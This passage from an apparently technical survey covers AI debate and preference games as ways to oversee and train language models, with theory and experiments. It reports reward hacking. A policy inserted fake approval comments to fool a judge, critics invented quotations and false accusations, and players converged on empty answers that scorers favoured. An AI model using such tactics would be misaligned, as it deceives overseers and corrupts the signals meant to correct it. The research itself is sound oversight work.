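The factor of ten in this example measures how fragile the argument is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, at every level, an error of at most ε in the probability of each subclaim can change the verdict on the main claim with probability at most ρε. Ten functions that must all work give ρ = 10, and a proof with 1,000 indispensable steps gives ρ = 1,000. If two thirds of a large literature supports a drug and the claim is that most studies support it, then ρ = 4, because Bob would have to doubt each supporting study by 25% to be sure of overturning the majority.

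An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, and its main theorem contained an error. The corrected version of July 2026 proves two results about a debate with d levels of splitting, which together imply that Alice does best to answer truthfully. First, if Alice knows the answers to all her subclaims and her argument is ρ-stable, she can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) by telling the truth, whatever Bob does. Second, whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that limits her average reward to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly. This result doesn't require a stable argument, and Bob needs only moderately more computation than Alice.

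With ρ = 4 and d = 5, the reward for honesty is 1/4,096. A developer would need on the order of 1,000 debates to get a useful training signal, far fewer than the roughly 100,000 needed if Bob picked among ten subclaims at random. But in the proof, each subclaim that Alice adds per level multiplies Bob's computation by eight. The method saves the most work when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims, but that number has to stay small. To guarantee that more than 95% of Alice's answers are right in this example, the theorem also requires that stable arguments exist for all but about two questions in a million.

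Debate also has trouble with true answers that have only fragile arguments. Alice can lose with a correct proof, because the rules can't distinguish it from an obfuscated one. On such a question, debate can be worse than a comparison, in which the judge might simply have recognised the right answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that computers could check mathematical subclaims written as formal proofs, while prover-estimator debate handled claims that rest on many uncertain observations. Nobody yet knows how many important claims have stable arguments.

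When debate fails in this way, developers can at least detect it from the reward. If Bob has learned to play well and Alice can't support her answers, her average reward falls below a known threshold. The reward in a preference game can't be used this way, because both players earn one half at equilibrium whether or not they can support their answers.

### When the judge makes the same mistake every time

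All these guarantees rely on the judge getting the last disputed point right. One well-known reason she might not is belief bias, the tendency to judge whether an argument is sound by how believable its conclusion seems.

Kovařík and Carey suggest modelling a biased judge as someone who starts with the wrong expectations. In the treatment example, a sceptic might start at 12% instead of 50%. If she weighs all the evidence fairly, ten turns per player bring her to 50%. She is still too sceptical, but the debate has helped. If she also gives each study in favour of the treatment only half the weight it deserves, the same debate takes her from 12% down to 8%. The debate is now worse than a comparison of answers, and extra turns won't help because the players have already presented all the evidence. So debate may help a judge who starts with the wrong belief, but she may be better off without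 it if she weighs arguments unfairly.

Debate can also direct the judge to the steps she gets wrong. Suppose a written argument has 1,000 steps and the judge gets 99% of them right, but always makes the same mistakes on the other ten. A dishonest critic can win by pointing to even one correct step that she wrongly rejects, and a dishonest Alice can build her argument around a false step that she wrongly accepts. A judge who is 99% accurate on randomly chosen steps could therefore decide nearly every debate wrongly if the dishonest player knows her weaknesses. She might have been right more often than not if she had just compared the answers without a debate.

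In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether any version of their theorem could hold if the judge errs on a limited set of questions. Prover-estimator debate is also vulnerable to such errors, because Alice chooses which subclaim the human judge sees. If the judge is wrong about that subclaim, Bob loses reward for giving the correct probability.

### Winning strategies that training may not find

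Even with a perfect judge, an honest strategy that wins is only useful if training finds it. The proof for prover-estimator debate, for example, constructs Bob's strategy by repeatedly adjusting his probabilities wherever Alice could tell them apart from the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can run this procedure, because each adjustment requires knowing the true answers. The construction proves that a fairly small program could play well as Bob, but training would have to find that program in some other way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that she always learns against an opponent who has adapted to her.

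Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) examine the learning problem directly in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. They argue that AI models will probably surpass people mainly because they have learned more about the world, and less because they can solve the hard computational problems of earlier theory. In their model, questions arrive one at a time. A proposer answers yes or no, the proposer and a responder argue, and the judge gives a verdict. The players don't know in advance how the judge decides, and they never see the true answer.

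One example shows how a false answer can persist. The question is the same every round, and the proposer chooses an answer and one of two arguments. The judge always reaches the truth when she hears the strong argument, but when she hears the weak one, her verdict depends entirely on what the responder says. The proposer doesn't know which argument is strong, so it sticks with any combination that wins. If the proposer starts with the false answer and the weak argument, and the responder goes along with it, they repeat the mistake forever. This happens one time in four, so 1,000 rounds produce at least 250 wrong answers on average. If the responder always argues the other side, the average is at most 1.5.

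A responder who only minimises its worst-case losses has no reason to oppose, because a proposer with the strong argument could win every round anyway. Lechner and colleagues therefore suggest measuring regret, which leaves out the rounds the responder couldn't have won. They prove that the number of wrong answers is at most the sum of both players' regrets. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a responder would probably still learn to oppose, since opposing would win it more rounds. So the example is a stronger objection to using worst-case loss as a standard than to self-play.

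Low regret doesn't guarantee correct answers. In another example, the true answer is easy to learn, but the winning argument is different for every question and the proposer has to guess it. An honest proposer can lose half of the debates, so losing is weak evidence that an answer was wrong. Lechner and colleagues prove that players with the best possible worst-case regret can still get half of the questions wrong, while two cooperating players make at most one mistake.

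They conclude that training debaters to cooperate may be promising. But their cooperating players already share the goal of answering correctly, and a developer who could give models that goal would have little need for debate. Without that goal, cooperating players could again agree on a lie.

The results on wrong verdicts are more worrying. When the judge is always right, cooperating players in one example make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however many questions they face. If she gives an average of 100 wrong verdicts, they make at least 150 mistakes, whatever strategy they use. In general, a task that takes d mistakes to learn from a perfect judge can take on the order of d × k mistakes if she gives k wrong verdicts. If a learner is instead shown the answer to each question, and k of those answers are wrong, the best methods make only slightly more than k mistakes once k is large.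 Players don't see the correct answers in either debate or preference games, but Lechner and colleagues don't compare the two, so it is unknown which one the same unreliable judge would harm more.

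## What experiments with debate as a training signal have found

Experiments on debate can measure judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right after the judge reads the debate, or proposer accuracy, the share of questions that the model itself answers correctly. Proposer accuracy matters more because the trained model will usually answer alone. Either measure can rise without the other, and the early experiments measured only judge accuracy.

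### Early tests with people and untrained models

In 2022, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people debate questions from QuALITY, the long-passage reading task that Wen and colleagues later used. They tried one turn per debater and then two. According to Kenton and colleagues' summary, neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

Debate worked better when the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't. In 2023, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues found that debate helped such judges when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were GPT-4. Khan, Hughes and colleagues reported gains with language models as debaters in 2024. Elasky and colleagues note that the advantage shrinks once the judge can read the passage too, which suggests that the debaters helped partly just by supplying evidence from it. A 2024 study by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues included tasks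 such as mathematics and coding, where the judge was weaker than the debaters but had the same information. These tasks are closer to the situation debate is meant for, and the gains were smaller.

These studies mostly compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and nobody argues back. The experimenters usually assign the answer at random, so the adviser defends the wrong one half the time. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) consider this a weak baseline. Beating it only shows that judges do better when they hear both sides than when they hear a single side that is wrong half the time.

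In open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to defend. This is fairer, but it makes judge accuracy hard to interpret. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a judge who believes whatever the adviser says. As the adviser, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer to school mathematics problems more than 90% of the time, so this judge would also be right more than 90% of the time without providing any oversight.

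They propose measuring how much more a model earns by arguing for the truth:

$$\log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}$$

Here p_true is the probability that the judge gives the true answer when the model argues for it, and p_false is the probability that the judge gives the false answer when the model argues for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is 0.29. For the judge who believes everything, the difference is zero, because the model gets the same reward for lying as for telling the truth.

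In a small test with 100 school mathematics problems, the debaters had a calculator and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, did not. Debate gave correct answers the largest advantage. Consultancy did worse than asking the judge for an opinion without any arguments. A simple stand-in for RLHF, in which the judge read one argument and estimated the probability that its conclusion was right, also did no better than the judge's unaided opinion. Extra turns of debate made no significant difference, though the problems may have been too easy to need them.

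*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), by Arnesen, Rein and Michael, reports that training debaters through self-play significantly improved the judge's verdicts, whereas an earlier attempt to train debaters, by Radhakrishnan in 2023, had not. Both projects assigned each debater an answer to defend, so training could improve the arguments, but the experiments couldn't show whether a model learns to choose better answers.

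### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues let the proposer write its own solution and compared an open consultant with a proposer and critic. They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. They scored judges by macro-F1, which weights identifying correct and incorrect solutions equally, so a judge who accepts everything scores badly even if most solutions are correct. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often judges who reached the right verdict had worked through the solution themselves instead of summarising the debaters.

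| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy (points) | Judge checked the solution itself, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Grid puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

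The last two gains are statistically indistinguishable from zero. In those pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, so the judge had little to learn from it. The judges also checked less once they had a critic's opinion to summarise. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the critic classifies solutions better than the judge and the judge verifies the critic's claims. It isn't enough for a model to be better at checking solutions than at writing them, since that was true in all five pairs.

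Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions they rejected barely changed. This is the more useful improvement for training, because accepting a wrong solution rewards the model for its error. Adding a second consultant did not produce the same gain on the programming problems, so extra text alone does not explain the critic's effect there. Rebuttals contributed almost nothing. Judges who saw only the first critique reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time as judges who saw the full debate.

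Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the better critics were paired with the more careful judges, so the experiment can't show which of the two conditions matters more. The gain for the larger Qwen pair also fell from 14 points to 7.3 when the judge was given a simpler prompt. Human judges may respond differently from AI ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports this contrast in its title and tests panels of judges as a possible remedy.

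The critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiment were not trained and received no reward for misleading the judge, so a critic rewarded for winning might behave very differently.

### Training a stronger model with a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, provide the most direct evidence so far that debate can reduce reward hacking during training. They used mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, training on half of them and testing on the other half. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solved 66.7% of the test problems on its own. The policy, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, started slightly below that score and soon surpassed it.

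Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to measure progress and to reward one comparison run, but not to compute the debate reward. The comparison run gives a rough idea of the best result to expect.

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| Program checks the final answer | 1 | 77.3% |

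Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and verified answers, though that was only two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate really has the higher peak, but they warn that this figure is too high because their calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

The results after the peak matter more. Accuracy declined with the judge alone but mostly held with debate. On a task without an answer key, a developer can't see when accuracy peaks and so doesn't know when to stop training, which makes a method that stays near its peak much more useful than one that declines afterward.

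Kenton and colleagues tracked reward hacking with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely the judge's verdicts follow the truth:

$$\text{MCC} = (a - b)\,\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{q\,(1-q)}}$$

Here a is the share of correct solutions the judge accepts, and b is the share of wrong solutions the judge accepts. Of all the solutions, p is the share that are correct and q is the share the judge accepts. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts have no relation to the truth scores 0. Suppose a model writes 700 correct solutions and 300 wrong ones, before and after it learns to sound convincing.

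| | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Average reward | Verdicts that are right | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 630 of 700 | 90 of 300 | 0.72 | 84% | 0.61 |
| After | 680 of 700 | 240 of 300 | 0.92 | 74% | 0.29 |

The reward has risen by 0.20, but the model is no better at mathematics. This is easier to see from the correlation than from the share of correct verdicts, because a judge who accepted all 1,000 solutions would still be right 70% of the time.

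In the real experiment, the correlation fell steadily when the judge read only the solutions, but stayed stable for much longer with a critic. Debate took more steps to reach its peak, partly because Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player training stable, and because only half of each batch trained the proposer.

### How the model fooled the judge

Without a critic, the model learned to add comments to its solutions written as if the judge or an opponent had already approved them. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

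In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters, in order, to the top of a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary always types the top letter. Letter 8 is done by lunchtime, and the task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters. If k of the first seven letters remain, the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch or may type it at any point among them after lunch, which gives k + 2 possible orders. Adding these up over every possible set of remaining letters gives 704. The model's solution assumed that letter 9 always comes next, so it counted only the 2⁷ = 128 sets of letters that might remain from the first seven. The solution included a passage in which an imaginary opponent checked each step and found no flaws. The judge repeated the steps and accepted 128.

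A critic can break this pattern by giving the judge something specific to check. In another problem, the proposer had to find the smallest possible value of an expression. It used a condition that is necessary but not sufficient and got about 15.86, when the right answer is about 15.97. The critic pointed out that no allowed numbers produce that value, and the judge rejected the solution.

Smaller training sets made the hacking worse. With a fifth of the problems, the model trained on verified answers did much better on problems it had seen than on new ones. Gains in the judge's reward carried over to new problems more easily. Kenton and colleagues suggest that one trick for fooling a judge can work on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, training on a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could lead the model to fool it on all of them.

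### Why the critiques had to be short

These results depended on limiting the critic to between 50 and 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues think this is the default result of debate training with current models and protocols. A word limit creates a milder problem, because it stops a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

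Even with the limit, the critic learned some bad habits. It often pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems, for example by asking whether a number was supposed to be real or complex. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. The instruction to be an honest broker did not change the behaviour it finally learned, because the reward for winning outweighed the prompt.

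To test a weaker judge, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words. Its verdicts were then most reliable when the proposer could rebut the critique, less reliable with a critique alone, and least reliable with no critic. Training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal produced a model almost as accurate as training with the normal judge and a critique alone. The rebuttal didn't help with the normal judge, which fits Elasky and colleagues' finding. A rebuttal seems to help more when the judge can't work out the answer without it.

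In the debates, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem, and the proposer replied in bold type and capitals. The judge's verdicts still improved, perhaps because the judge could compare two untrustworthy accounts instead of relying on one.

In another experiment, the proposer's prompt told it to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. Accuracy began much lower than in the ordinary runs but recovered to about the same peak, both with and without a critic. Apparently, the proposer could win more easily by solving the problem correctly than by hiding a mistake. Kenton and colleagues say this is a mild test, because a model that has learned to deceive may be harder to change than one prompted to deceive. When they prompted both players to mislead the handicapped judge, the proposer recovered but the critic kept inventing errors.

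Training a critic to be useful is also hard. Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and used the true answers to train a critic in two ways. The critic learned reasonably well when it only had to say whether a solution was correct, but improved slowly when it had to bring the judge to the correct verdict. So it could often tell which solutions were wrong, but had trouble convincing the judge, whose verdicts may have been too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to change.

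The rules of this debate may have contributed to the difficulty. The judge has to decide whether the final answer is correct, regardless of how good the reasoning is. Even after a critic exposes a false step, the answer could still be right, so the judge may have to solve the problem from scratch. In the prime-counting debate described earlier, by contrast, one false claim was enough to lose.

### A critic that made the judge worse

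Wells, Velja and colleagues ran a similar experiment at about the same time, and their critic did learn to hack the judge. Several differences between the two experiments could explain this.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class | Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct |
| Frozen judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the same Qwen model |
| Problems | Hard enough to leave room for improvement | MATH, an older set that the policy had largely mastered |
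| Limit on reasoning | Not artificially shortened | 768 tokens |
| Limit on critiques | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens |
| Judge during training | Stayed reliable for much longer than without a critic | Rejected more and more correct solutions |

The critic learned to attack every solution in strong, emotional language, for example by calling a complete proof incomplete. When each side had two turns, it first agreed that a solution was correct and then attacked it in its final statement, after which the proposer could not reply. Speaking last probably helped the critic, as the theory of debate suggests, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the critic also spoke last in the short version of Kenton and colleagues' debate.

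The easier problems may explain much of this. If 90% of the solutions are correct, then in 90% of cases the critic can win only by talking the judge out of a correct verdict, so it mostly practices misleading. With harder problems, more of the solutions contain real errors, so honest criticism wins more often. Kenton and colleagues think that because the policy mastered MATH early, Wells and colleagues artificially shortened its reasoning, which would have reintroduced some errors. Longer critiques and a weaker judge would also have made exaggeration more effective.

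Proposer accuracy still rose throughout. With the Llama judge, it ended up higher than when a lone proposer tried to persuade the judge, and lower than with verified answers. A model can improve while its judge deteriorates because training depends on the difference in reward between correct and incorrect solutions. Suppose the critic's arguments lead the judge to accept only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of incorrect ones. If 80% of the solutions are correct, only 35% of the verdicts are right, which is worse than chance. But the average reward is 0.17, so a correct solution earns 0.03 more than average and an incorrect one 0.12 less, and training still favours correct solutions.

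This can't continue indefinitely, because if the critic won every time, all solutions would earn zero and the proposer would learn nothing. The proposer and critic are also the same model, which has therefore spent half its training learning to make false accusations, and nobody has shown that this behavior stays confined to its role as critic. The encouraging result is preliminary, since the published curves come from a single random seed and Wells and colleagues spent more effort on the prompts for debate than on those for the lone persuader.

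### Does the critic have to learn?

If a critic's main contribution is the first objection, a model that simply follows a prompt might be good enough, with no adversarial training. Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). They did not train any models. Instead, they imitated training by generating many responses and selecting those that did best with the judge:

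1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes 50 solutions to a problem and 50 critiques of each solution. In some tests, it also writes 20 rebuttals to each critique.
2. The judge, usually the smaller Qwen3.6-35B, estimates the probability that each solution is correct after reading the arguments.
3. To imitate a trained critic, the researchers favour the critiques that lower this probability most.
4. To imitate a trained proposer, they favour the solutions with the highest remaining probability.
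5. They check whether the favoured solutions are actually correct.

Selection can be weak or strong. Drawing n solutions at random, with replacement, and keeping the best one picks the solution ranked r out of N from the bottom with probability

$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^{n} - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^{n}$$

With N = 50, every solution has a 2% chance of being chosen when n = 1, and the judge's favourite has an 18% chance when n = 10. The method lets researchers strengthen the proposer and the critic separately, but one problem with all its rebuttals takes more than 50,000 responses and costs about $500.

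The experiments used 28 problems, drawn from programming contests (LiveCodeBench), grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) and theorems to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Without a critic, stronger selection by the judge made the programming solutions more convincing but less accurate, which is reward hacking. On the grid puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 points. Solutions selected with a critic were generally more accurate than those selected by the judge alone, and the critic countered the reward hacking on the programming problems.

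Selecting the most damaging critiques brought no clear further gain, but one pair of critiques shows why it might sometimes help. The task was to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a tree with several equal branches. The proposer had guessed a formula from a single example. For two branches of length one, the formula gives 6. A weak critique wrongly confirmed this value and left the judge 59% confident in the solution. A stronger one gave 4 as the right number, and the judge's confidence fell to zero.

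The judge was right to reject the formula, but the number in the winning critique is also wrong. The correct number is 5, because after the first step, each attempt to reach the other branch takes two steps and succeeds half the time, which adds four steps on average. Arcadia Alignment's researchers count the critique as a successful counterexample, and it did lead the judge to the right verdict, but it also shows that a judge can become more accurate by believing an incorrect argument.

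Rebuttals raised accuracy on the programming problems and grid puzzles, but on Lean they lowered accuracy while making the proposer's solutions more convincing. The instructions forbade the proposer to admit a mistake, and the judge had to guess whether a proof would pass a computer check, so the judge may have found a confident defence of a broken proof hard to reject. On Lean, giving the proposer extra thinking time, matched to the length of the debate, worked better than debate, but it worked worse on the other two tasks.

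According to a follow-up comment on the study, averaging the judge's verdict over many ordinary critiques had a large effect, but picking out the harshest critique had little, except on programming problems with rebuttals. Much of the benefit of extra critiques may therefore come from reducing noise in the judge's verdicts, which doesn't require an opponent that learns.

Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in preliminary experiments. Frozen critics, which did not learn alongside the proposer, did no better than the judge alone, and the researchers concluded that training both together is essential. The disagreement may come from how much optimisation pressure each method puts on the proposer. Selecting among 50 solutions can find one that gets past a frozen critic, but it can't teach the proposer a trick that works on the next problem. Over many training steps, a proposer can learn what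 a frozen critic misses, just as it learns what a frozen judge misses. Arcadia Alignment's researchers acknowledge that their method can't detect this, and that an optimised critic might become useful only once the proposer has learned to exploit an ordinary one. Their critics also worked without hidden reasoning. They sometimes raised several false objections before a real one, and by then the judge had good reason to doubt them.

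### Debate against a preference game

Nearly all these experiments compare debate against either a judge scoring a single answer or a lone persuader. In both baselines the judge sees only one answer, whereas in a preference game the judge compares two. The results therefore show that adding a critic can help when the judge would otherwise see one answer alone, but not how much a second answer would have helped without any criticism.

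Kenton and colleagues ran one relevant test, in which they showed the judge two solutions that the same model had written for the same problem and asked which was better. The preferred solution earned 1 and the other 0. This is a simple self-play preference game, close to the practical version of SPO. They hoped that seeing a correct solution beside an incorrect one would make the judge less likely to be fooled.

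Instead, the model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge read one solution at a time. Kenton and colleagues say that the judge chose between solutions for reasons other than correctness. This may be partly because the judge must pick a winner even when both solutions are right or both are wrong. If a model solves 73% of problems, this happens at least 60% of the time when the judge compares two of its solutions to the same problem. In those comparisons, the reward depends on something other than correctness, such as how well the model wrote up the solution. A judge who reads each solution separately can accept both or reject both.

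This is evidence against the idea that competition between answers is enough, at least for mathematics. But the test was preliminary. It used the full dataset, with no problems held out for testing, and Kenton and colleagues compared it only with a matching run in which the judge read single solutions, not with debate. Ranking debate above this preference game therefore means combining two comparisons made under different conditions. The test also lacked refinements such as the KL penalty in Nash learning or SPPO's estimates of win rates from several answers.

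In other settings, comparison works better than scoring. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) tested two AI judges on descriptions of a simulated spacecraft landing and found that both were more accurate when they compared attempts than when they scored them one by one. The stronger judge gave so many attempts a 0 or a 9 that half of the relevant pairs tied, but it almost never produced a tie when it ranked them. In *ReinDriveGen* (2026), a system that generates videos of unusual driving scenes, training on single scores sometimes led to reward hacking, and training on comparisons produced more realistic vehicles. One landing or video can be slightly better than another, so there is nearly always a relevant difference to judge, whereas two correct answers to a mathematics problem differ only in how the model presents them.

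## Adding criticism to a preference game

A preference game can let its players see each other's answers. Since 2024, researchers have added more players, made the players take turns and asked the judge to compare whole conversations. Others have given the judge written criticism to read before it compares two answers. These changes correct a mistaken judge only to the extent that, like debate, they let a player see the rival's answer, give the judge an objection to read and allow a reply.

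### More rivals

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, extend Nash learning to n players. (They are a different group from the Wu and colleagues who developed SPPO.) Player i submits an answer y_i and earns

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(y_i \succ \{y_j\}_{j \neq i} \mid x)\big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the probability that the judge prefers y_i to the whole group of other answers. The argument for more players is that a single opponent represents only one mix of answers at a time, so a policy that trains against it may swing back and forth or explore too narrowly. If the judge scores each answer, the Bradley-Terry formula extends to groups. An answer that scores one point higher than each of two rivals wins 58% of the time, compared with 73% against one such rival.

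In the theoretical version, each player updates on its average win rate against all the others. If all players start from the same model, they stay identical, and the update is the same as SPPO's. The extra players therefore matter only if they differ, so the practical method, MNPO, uses earlier versions of the model as the other players. The judge still compares only pairs of answers from the current model. A weighted combination of the earlier versions serves as a baseline, and training widens the gap between winner and loser relative to it, which should make each update less abrupt.

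Wu, Huang and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B for three rounds with a reward model as the judge. The first two scores below are based on GPT-5-mini's judgments, and the other two on questions with known answers. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

| Gemma-2-9B model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | TruthfulQA | Mathematics and coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.15 | 44.97 | 70.75 | 46.61 |
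| SPPO | 55.97 | 43.89 | 71.48 | 47.33 |
| INPO | 56.09 | 48.03 | 71.24 | 47.10 |
| MNPO | 57.27 | 52.26 | 70.26 | 48.10 |

The clearest gain is on Arena-Hard, which is scored by another AI judge. The last column averages four tests, and MNPO's lead over SPPO there comes from a single problem. MNPO solved one of 30 problems (3.33%) in a competition where the other two methods solved none, which adds 0.83 points to its average, slightly more than its whole lead.

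A variant gives each player a different judge, for example one that rewards helpfulness and one that rewards brevity. That could help when judges make different mistakes, but the game isn't constant-sum anymore, so the convergence guarantee no longer holds. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) also studies a game with more than two players. It proves that an equilibrium exists in which all players use the same policy, but there may be others in which their policies differ.

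In all these games, the players write without seeing each other's answers and cannot object or reply. If the judge prefers a false answer to the true one 70% of the time, adding a third or fourth player who submits the false answer doesn't change that preference.

### A rival who answers second

Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, let one player see the other's answer. They borrow the idea from the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets where one firm moves first. A leader with policy π gives an answer y. A follower with policy ω reads the prompt and y, then gives its own answer y'. The leader maximises, and the follower minimises,

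$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x) + \tau^F\,\mathrm{KL}(\omega, \omega_{\text{ref}})\big] - \tau^L\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

With both penalties above zero, the game has exactly one solution, provided that the reference model gives every answer some probability. The proof reduces the game to two ordinary RLHF problems. Once the leader has answered, the follower simply maximises a reward, namely the probability that the judge prefers y' to y. Its best policy is

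$$\omega^*(y' \mid x, y) \propto \omega_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x, y)\,\exp\big(P(y' \succ y \mid x)/\tau^F\big)$$

This depends on the leader's answer but not on how often the leader gives it. Each possible answer y therefore has a fixed value for the leader, which is its win rate against the follower's best reply. The leader maximises that value as if it were an ordinary reward.

Without penalties, the leader can give the same answer every time, choosing the one that keeps the most support against its strongest rival. If 40% of people rank the answers A, B, C, another 30% rank them B, C, A, and the other 30% rank them C, A, B, the leader gives A. The follower replies with C, and 40% of people still prefer A. If the leader gave B or C, the follower could reply with an answer that left only 30% preferring the leader's. Pásztor and colleagues see this consistency as an advantage over a Nash policy,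 which has to randomise in a cycle like this. But if the three groups are almost equal, a tiny change in their sizes can make the leader switch answers, as it can with a policy that maximises a Bradley-Terry score.

The follower is most useful when one person can ask for several attempts. If the groups are equally large, a user in the first group, who wants A, gets it within two draws from the Nash policy 56% of the time and within three draws 70% of the time. With a leader and follower, she gets it within two attempts 67% of the time and always within three, because the follower moves around the cycle instead of repeating answers.

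### What the follower earns

The follower earns reward for writing an answer that the judge prefers to the leader's. Suppose again that the judge prefers a false answer F to a true answer T with probability 0.7. If the leader gives T, the follower's best reply is F, so the "improved" answer is false. If the leader gives F, the follower's best reply is to repeat it, which wins half the time. The leader therefore earns 0.3 with T and 0.5 with F, and at equilibrium both players give F, as in the ordinary preference game.

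But nothing in the objective stops the follower from including an objection in its answer. Suppose that T, together with an explanation of the mistake in F, wins 80% of the time. The leader's choice then changes:

| Leader's answer | Follower's best reply | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| T | F | 0.3 |
| F | T, with an explanation of the mistake in F | 0.2 |

The leader now does better by telling the truth, but the follower still answers F, so a user who asks for the second attempt gets the false answer. The leader also can't defend T against objections. If a spurious objection to T raised the follower's win rate from 70% to 85%, the leader's payoff for T would fall to 0.15, and it would go back to answering F. The follower points out a fault only when doing so wins the comparison, and it gains as much from an invented fault if the judge believes it.

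Training may not lead the follower to write objections. Pásztor and colleagues use one model for both roles and prompt the follower with "Improve the previous answer!", which invites a revision more than a critique. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) goes further and instructs the follower not to mention, quote or reference the previous answer. Its follower is meant instead to find answers on which several preference models disagree, while the leader tries to avoid such disagreement. This may protect training from a judge's erratic judgments of unfamiliar answers, but not from mistakes that all the preference models share.

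*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) surveys other leader-follower methods. In one of them, STA-RLHF, the follower is the reward model, so "sequential" in this literature often doesn't mean that one model responds to another's answer.

### How the second answers turned out

Pásztor and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, with a judge that combined five scorers, one each for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Simpler answers scored better on complexity, and shorter ones scored better on verbosity. The judge's preference for one answer over another was the share of scorers that rated it higher. For 57% of prompts, the judge's preferences among 20 sample answers contained at least one cycle.

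The judge preferred the leader's answers to the original model's 73% of the time and to a Nash-MD model's about half the time. For the follower's answers, the figures were 80% and 59%. The follower also won 60% of the time when it revised the Nash-MD model's answers, which it had never seen in training. The untrained model won only 36% of the time when it revised those answers. A preference game can therefore teach a model to respond to a rival, and a prompt alone was not enough.

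It is less clear whether the second answers were more correct. In a larger experiment, the policy started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and a 70-billion-parameter model judged its answers. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where an evaluator compares answers, the follower's revisions had a higher length-controlled win rate than the leader's answers (44.6% versus 35.0%). But the follower scored lower on IFEval (61.9% versus 71.7%), where a program, not an evaluator with its own preferences, checks whether answers obey instructions such as a word limit. Training didn't cause this drop, since the untrained model had scored 59.9% in the follower's role. Pásztor and colleagues suspect the follower's longer prompt did.

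A run with Qwen2.5-1.5B shows more directly that a follower can share the leader's flaws. With one setting, both players reached an 85% win rate against the original model, the leader's highest in that comparison. They did it by answering every prompt with a short, uninformative request for more details, which the scorers for brevity and simplicity rated highly. The follower could see the leader's empty answer but gained nothing by criticizing it, because an equally empty answer scored just as well.

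### Who trains the critic?

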